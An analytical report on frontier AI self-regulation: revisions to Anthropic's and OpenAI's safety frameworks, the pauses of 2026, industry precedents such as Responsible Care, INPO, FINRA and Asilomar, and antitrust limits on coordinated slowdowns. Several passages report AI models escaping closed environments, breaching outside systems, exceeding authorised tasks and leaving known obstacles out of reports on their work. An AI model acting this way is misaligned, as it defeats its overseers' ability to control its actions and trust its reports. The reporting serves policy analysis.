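Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. The policy's changelog shows that some changes made it stricter and others made it looser. These are the most important changes.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or made conditional | Anthropic's reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | An early threshold for autonomous abilities no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; assessments can be six months apart instead of three | Those abilities did not require the stronger safeguards; frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing |
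| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate levels for automated AI research, with more detail | Anthropic no longer has to define tests for the next safety level before it gets there | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None listed | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The models concerned did not warrant it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports, outside review and public safety goals | The promise to hold back without adequate safeguards depends on competitors | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
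| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None listed | None needed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public risk report | At least 200 employees see the full report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | The company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive |

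Most of these changes are modest, and some were made for good reasons. For example, a thorough test twice a year may well find more than a hurried one every three months. The change in version 3.0 matters much more for a standard on the pace of AI development. Anthropic had described version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

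In version 3, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

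If one competitor is close behind and careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but does not commit to it. Anthropic is also the one that judges the evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it often won't have enough.

Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise before it had been tested. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty is reasonable, but it implies that the original promise was never very reliable.

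Anthropic has done better with the new duties in version 3. It published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In October, almost three months early, it met a goal to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that was at least as good as its public bug bounty. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of reaching this goal when it set it, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Both commitments took work to fulfil, but Anthropic graded the second one itself, and neither required it to slow down.

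In November Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article citing the Financial Times. Even reaching the policy's threshold for automated research would not automatically slow the company. It plans to respond mainly with stronger security, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports.

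### How OpenAI changed its framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months after Anthropic's first policy. At the time, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune. It first revised the framework in April 2025, when it dropped the low and medium levels and kept only High and Critical, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI also added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model.

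Other parts of the revision were stricter. OpenAI began researching whether models could conceal their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said the revision focused on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for reducing them sufficiently. Experts disagreed about whether the new framework was an improvement. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the framework appeared right before OpenAI released its o3 model, and objected that it covered only dangers specific enough to name and measure.

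OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 after finding that it met the current framework's Critical threshold for hacking and High threshold for self-improvement. It was OpenAI's first release at the High level for self-improvement, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

This does not prove that OpenAI broke a promise. The framework allows releases with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The 2023 limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards, so it might have allowed the release too. But OpenAI itself measured the capability and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. A reader of the 2023 framework might have expected OpenAI not to release a model this dangerous at hacking.

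OpenAI's practice has also become stricter than its written framework in some respects. In August it began requiring a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Under this system, staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes. OpenAI was still planning to add such safeguards to a revised framework.

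### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back important work at least four times in the second half of 2026. In each case the company made the decision itself, and no outside rule required it.

The first slowdown followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then began its two-week pause in reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the company also delayed much of the work on that model until it could meet stricter security requirements.

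OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them. According to its later figures, other models used most of the computing power that Astra lost. The public evidence for the pause also comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face could confirm that the attack had happened but could not see which training runs had stopped.

A company whose agents have just escaped has practical reasons to stop and repair its systems, whether or not it promised to. Semafor's technology editor pointed out in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) that OpenAI had allowed its models to conspire and escape.

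Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about pausing after their models broke into outside systems, and any shared rule would have had to specify which decision was right.

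OpenAI's next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was shorter but broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models. A model had escaped from a closed environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Verge. In another incident, an agent got access to a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

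OpenAI lost about eleven days of work on its best models to the pause. InfoCom reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the pause set it back against competitors, and cited it as an example of a choice it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. As in August, outsiders learned about the length and scope of the pause from OpenAI, which also decided when it was safe to resume.

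In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to its authorised tasks and how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company went nearly two months without an upgrade to its best model while competing with Anthropic for business customers and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Outsiders could confirm that the model had not been released, but they could not see whether OpenAI's researchers kept using it.

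The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a related fault. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway. The company may have been right that the new model was good enough, since the withheld one had done worse overall. But no published standard would have let outsiders predict that OpenAI would withhold one model and release the other.

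Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

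This makes the delay better evidence of willingness than OpenAI's emergency pauses. Six weeks is a substantial part of the usual gap between the leading American companies, and the reassigned staff could have worked on new capabilities. However, Lifland expects the later start to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. In early December the delay had weeks left, and the public evidence for it was Anthropic's own account. The embedded evaluators might confirm it if Anthropic lets them see and report enough.

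### What a voluntary pause can prove

Anthropic's supporters and critics can both find evidence in its wider record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz sets out complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Amodei's reply. Calvin points to $500 billion in computing deals, the weaker commitments in version 3 of the policy, and a separate framework for regulators that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei points to the delayed release of Mythos, aggressive filtering of biological information, a clash with the US Department of War, and the company's refusal to sell to businesses based in China.

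Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list came at a substantial cost, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The choices are evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for its principles, but they are weaker evidence that it would obey a rule it had come to think was mistaken.

Seeing a company pause is evidence that its safety policy constrains it only if the company would have been less likely to pause without the policy. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy constrains the company. If the company would almost certainly pause after a dangerous escape with or without the policy, seeing it pause should leave the observer's estimate at 50%. But if the company badly wants to continue, and would pause with a probability of 90% if the policy constrained it and only 10% if it did not, seeing it pause should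 raise the estimate to 90%.

The record contains no clear case of the second kind. Before its unconditional promise to pause took effect, Anthropic removed it, and the company was not following any earlier rule when it delayed pretraining. OpenAI's August slowdown came closer, because Astra was commercially valuable and OpenAI already had a written rule for models that reached the Critical level. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had reached that level and which work could resume, and it was already rewriting the framework.

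In June, by contrast, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which was already on sale. The order may not have been wise, but it clearly restrained the company.

Amodei has made another promise that would be hard to test. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Because the promise depends on what Anthropic believes, an outsider who thought the company should have stopped could not show that it had broken the promise. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

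Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models are better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but have become harder to control in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the options under discussion include halting the training of more advanced versions and keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories. Neither company has announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models.

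## When has self-regulation restrained other industries?

AI developers have been making public safety promises for only about three years, but other industries have tried to police themselves for decades. Four of these attempts differ in what members could lose by breaking the rules. American chemical companies at first risked little more than embarrassment. Nuclear utilities could face higher insurance costs and a federal shutdown, and brokers can lose the right to trade. Biologists who limited their own experiments in the 1970s soon had to follow rules to keep their research grants.

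### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not set targets for results. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size.

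A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, could reduce members' emissions without sanctions. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that plants above a certain size must report, whether or not they belong to the industry association. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these companies as participants in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison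 group.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Members had higher emissions than non-members when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, though they found no evidence that it had helped. The industry cut its emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while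 members continued at about their old rate.

Members may have looked dirtier at the start partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox's own explanation is that companies could hide behind membership. Outsiders could not easily tell a member that was working hard from one that had only signed, so a poor performer could join for protection. A trade association can also defend its industry's reputation without changing the industry's emissions.

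The chemical industry does seem to have gained that protection. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis than before it, and that this effect shrank once the industry formed a self-regulatory body. A standard for pacing AI could protect its signatories in the same way, by reassuring politicians and the public without slowing research.

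Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. By their main estimate, membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One possible reason for the difference is that a company benefits directly when its own plant doesn't explode, whereas most of the benefit of lower emissions goes to the neighbours. If so, voluntary standards should work better for securing AI systems against theft or escape, which protects the developer, than for slowing research, which mostly protects everyone else.

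After King and Lenox's study, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these changes seemed to be helping. Later studies that compared the years before and after certification became mandatory in 2005 were less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

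These results are a warning for AI schemes that rely on auditors, though they don't prove that certification achieved nothing. An auditor can truthfully certify that a company followed every procedure a standard prescribes, even if those procedures made no difference to the outcome.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how the institute worked when it was considering a similar body for oil companies.

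The institute inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the site, watching operators at work and in simulated emergencies. The institute then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

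Each year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A grade of 5 triggered a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Top grades also lowered a site's premiums from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer. No law required utilities to join the institute, but none had ever left. Leaving would have been expensive, because a utility would have had to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight and would have risked losing its cover.

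Pressure from other utilities was not always enough. In December 1984 the institute's inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The institute sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The plant shut down only in 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered it to. The institute then criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

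In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' shared position after Three Mile Island, when another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. King and Lenox report that Rees also gave much of the credit to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute itself had no legal authority over the utilities, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

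The industry later had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents to about a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because every nuclear utility belonged to it, so there is no comparison group like King and Lenox's, and because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Hassabis and the planned Standards Authority both drew, supervises American brokerage firms. It is a private corporation but is registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under a 1934 law (Sidley, 2024). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, but most take effect only after the SEC approves them.

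FINRA uses its powers often. From 2020 to 2024, it expelled 19 firms, barred 1,102 people, and ordered firms and individuals to pay about $402 million in fines and surrendered profits, according to its *Key Statistics*. These penalties are real, but the figures don't measure how much misconduct they prevent. FINRA also limits its incentive to punish members for money. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, its operating budget assumes that it will collect no fines, and it can spend any it does collect only on four approved purposes, such as investor education and better oversight systems.

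Expulsion from FINRA is a severe penalty because a broker generally can't do business without being a member. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel one member, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that federal law turns FINRA's membership decision into "a flat legal prohibition on trading securities" (quoted in The National Law Review). Immediate expulsion would have forced Alpine to close its trading business, and a later review could not have reversed that, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The ruling was preliminary and left Alpine's broader constitutional challenge to FINRA undecided.

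The ruling suggests that FINRA would be hard to copy without the government. If no law requires AI developers to belong to a standards body, an expelled company loses some prestige but can go on training models. If Congress made membership a condition of doing business, expulsion would become a serious threat, but courts would probably want a government agency to review each expulsion. The Standards Authority, as planned, could threaten companies only with expulsion from a body they aren't legally required to join.

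Fines on FINRA's scale would not make up for this. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* list a $20 million fine on UBS Financial Services for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. That is less than 0.002 per cent of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money this autumn.

### Asilomar and the limits on DNA research

Chemical companies, utilities and brokers regulated how they ran their businesses, but biologists in the 1970s came closer to pacing AI when they stopped some of their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including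 some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

The halt lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have widely observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had precautions to match its estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits.

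The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to review the work. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his NIH funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, although many chose to.

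The halt was easier than a slowdown in AI would be, for several reasons. It covered a short list of experiments, so biologists could tell whether their planned work was included. Few laboratories could do the work, and none had a product on the market that depended on it. The scientists were also waiting for a particular meeting rather than an unspecified improvement in safety. A halt on certain AI experiments, such as letting agents train their own successors unattended, would follow this precedent more closely than a limit on the overall speed of research.

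The grant rules are harder to copy because no public funder can threaten to withhold frontier developers' money. That money comes from investors and customers, many of whom want new models sooner.

### Standards that governments enforce

International finance offers examples of informal standards that became hard to ignore. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments created in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Countries that fail to comply risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, wrote the Basel III standards after the financial crisis of 2008. These include rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses, and each country's own regulators enforce them.

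Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) uses both examples to respond to a proposal AI executives made at the G7 summit in June. Hassabis had asked for a standards body led by the United States. The article recommends that the G7 accept the proposal, provided that governments and civil society take part and the rules are enforceable.

The comparison supports the second condition better than it supports the executives' offer. The two financial bodies show that a standard can have force without a treaty if national authorities decide to apply it. But public officials wrote those standards, so they are not evidence that companies would write equally demanding ones for themselves.

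### How frontier AI compares

King concluded from research on several industries that self-regulation needs above all a way to punish members that break the rules. More successful programmes also tend to have clear, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The history of the nuclear institute suggests that self-regulation also works better when members do not compete much with one another.

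| Scheme | Who checks | Cost of breaking the rules or leaving | Competition among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The company itself | Pressure from other members | Strong |
| Nuclear institute | Other utilities' staff, alongside the NRC | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, federal shutdown | Weak |
| FINRA | Its own examiners, under the SEC | Fines or loss of the right to trade | Strong |
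| DNA guidelines from 1976 | University committees and the NIH | Loss of grants | Mostly for scientific credit |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Evaluators whom the companies admit | Mainly bad publicity | Strong |

FINRA's rules bind securities firms that compete fiercely, so rivalry alone doesn't make a binding standard impossible. But those firms can't gain an advantage by staying out of FINRA. AI developers are as free as chemical companies to do as they like, and they have at least as much reason to race.

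The AI industry has some advantages. It has only a handful of frontier developers, far fewer than the 26 nuclear utilities, and a disaster at one of them could bring harsh regulation on all of them. The government also showed that it can stop a developer by forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. But no agency has the regular job of stepping in when a standards body reports a breach, the way the NRC stepped in at Peach Bottom.

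Peer inspection would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. When the National Commission considered an institute for the oil industry, a federal regulator warned that companies might not want inspections to reveal their proprietary technology to one another. Nuclear plants had fewer such secrets because their designs were more alike. AI is closer to oil, because a Google engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would probably learn some of the methods that keep Anthropic ahead.

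Independent evaluators avoid that problem but raise others. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that evaluators at Anthropic will either earn industry salaries from people invested in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors inside banks, since bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it.

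The nuclear institute partly answers the first objection. The utilities paid for it, its salaries matched the industry's, and many of its inspectors went back to jobs at utilities, yet it helped remove a member's executives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has nevertheless questioned whether a body that depends on the industry's money can be impartial. The nuclear case supports Karpf's second point, since the NRC backed the institute.

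AI also lacks the public data that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both report their emissions. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If every frontier developer, signatory or not, had to report a few figures about its automated research, outsiders could at least see whether a voluntary standard was making a difference.

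### Does self-regulation delay legislation?

Critics fear that self-regulation gives governments an excuse to wait. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found a clear example. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group, also wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations. An industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet.

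For years the group also urged the regulator to rely on voluntary practices instead of requiring every company to have a full safety management system. The government imposed that requirement only in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout and almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach.

The commission gives two more examples. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating toxic coal ash after electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

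Even the nuclear institute displaced some public oversight. The NRC made ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because the institute was doing similar work. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC did not issue a safety notice because the institute had already warned the utilities. The institute's warnings were confidential, so the public heard less about these problems. But the displacement was limited. The NRC still made about 6,000 other inspections a year, and in 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using the institute's evaluations in place of its own.

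Self-regulation may also have helped to prevent legislation on recombinant DNA. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s and passed none of them, partly because the NIH guidelines were already in place. The lack of a law seems to have done little harm, because the dangers turned out to be smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the NIH soon relaxed its rules. A government that waits for AI companies to regulate themselves is relying on the dangers of AI also turning out to be smaller than feared.

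AI companies reply that they want both standards and laws. Altman told leaders at the G7 summit, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." At the UN Security Council in September, he called for national and international standards, as Stan reports. Lehane and Amodei have asked for legislation and argue that voluntary rules can start sooner.

This reply has some historical support. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the government set strict standards and that the industry police its own standards, and both happened. Companies can also test which rules are practical before a legislature makes them permanent. But if regulators simply copy an industry's standards, any weaknesses carry over into law, as happened with offshore drilling.

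After the plan for a public-private AI regulator stalled, officials in Washington left the next step to the companies. The voluntary standard made further delay easier to justify, though it did not cause the initial delay.

Whether AI companies' standards complement law or replace it depends partly on which laws the companies will accept. OpenAI has supported state bills on outside assessment but does not want shared standards used as licences. The NRC can close a reactor, and the SEC can uphold a broker's expulsion. If a regulator lacked comparable authority over AI developers, a standards body would have little to threaten them with.

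## Does competition law let rivals agree to slow down?

A standards body with the power to punish its members would still face a legal problem if it tried to limit the speed of their research. Competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) lets rivals cooperate on safety but is hostile to agreements to produce less or improve more slowly. AI developers can probably agree on how to test a model, but agreeing on how fast to build a better one carries much more legal risk unless a statute permits or requires it.

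### Why a speed limit resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so courts interpret it as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

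A pact to slow AI research could count as a restriction on output. When oil producers agree to pump less, customers pay more per barrel. Similarly, if AI developers agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers pay the same price for a worse model than competition would have given them. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as per se illegal. The firm adds that a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently, but such a promise would not limit how fast any company develops AI.

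A court might not apply the per se rule. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that judges sometimes decline to use it for unfamiliar arrangements, or in industries where rivals must agree on some limits for the product to exist. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. AI companies can sell models without agreeing to slow down, so they would have to argue that their arrangement is unfamiliar.

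Shared testing methods are legally safer because each company remains free to decide what to do about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. They have since been negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also treats exchanges about vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques as relatively safe, but discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier. A testing standard would fall into the second group if one company's failed test obliged the others to stop.

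### When safety is the reason

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

In the Court's view, Congress had already chosen competition, so an association could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether bidding made buildings more dangerous. This reasoning also applies under the rule of reason, so AI companies could lose even if their agreement is not per se illegal. One of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents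 agencies and courts from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits.

Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. Harm to outsiders doesn't distinguish AI very well, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. AI companies might do better to stress that a pause would apply only to models that had failed a particular test, whereas the engineers' ban on bidding covered every job.

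A 1969 case more closely resembles an agreement to slow down. That January, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution-control equipment for cars. The companies had presented their sharing of patents and research as a cooperative effort against smog. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to install new equipment before a set date. The companies settled within the year, without a trial or an admission of guilt, and accepted a court order forbidding such agreements.

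The settlement does not bind later courts, but the case shows that the Justice Department has treated an agreement about the pace of technical development as a violation of Section 1, even without price-fixing. The department accused the carmakers of delaying a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be delaying one that might endanger it. Officials could reasonably consider that difference when deciding whether to sue, but under *Professional Engineers* it might not help the developers much in court.

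### How the design of a pause changes the risk

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pauses. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would stop work on it. Other developers would then hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the danger and met safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

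| Version | Who commits to what | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody commits; each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails | High; a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor | Lower than for a contract, but one company's failure still stops the others |
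| Legal requirement | A law obliges every company to pause | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Short of a law, the agreements that would restrain companies most are also the easiest to challenge in court. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection make a pause work, but also prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were. A private standard that passed more of the five tests of binding would therefore give a plaintiff better evidence.

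### What the research act protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it can limit any damages to the harm it actually caused, instead of three times that amount.

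The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably cover companies that designed safety tests together. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of members' products, and Felstead concludes that a development pause may therefore fall outside the act. It also excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably required to protect confidential information that members have contributed. This second exclusion fits a limit on self-improvement even more closely, and a shared rule against using new models in a company's own research would be hard to fit within the confidentiality exception.

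In 2004 Congress extended the act's protection to organisations that develop standards, but the act's definition of such an organisation expressly excludes the companies taking part. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI adopted an unlawful limit on the pace of AI development, the Authority might owe only single damages, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still owe triple damages.

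The Authority would also have to qualify under the act, which requires openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus decisions. Three companies writing rules for a whole industry would struggle to show a balance of interests unless they gave others a real say.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies or at least enabled them. Officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

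OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver for the companies to talk about safety and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane is probably right about most conversations on safety, but his argument does not cover agreements to limit the pace of development. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than a waiver for certain conversations.

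The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

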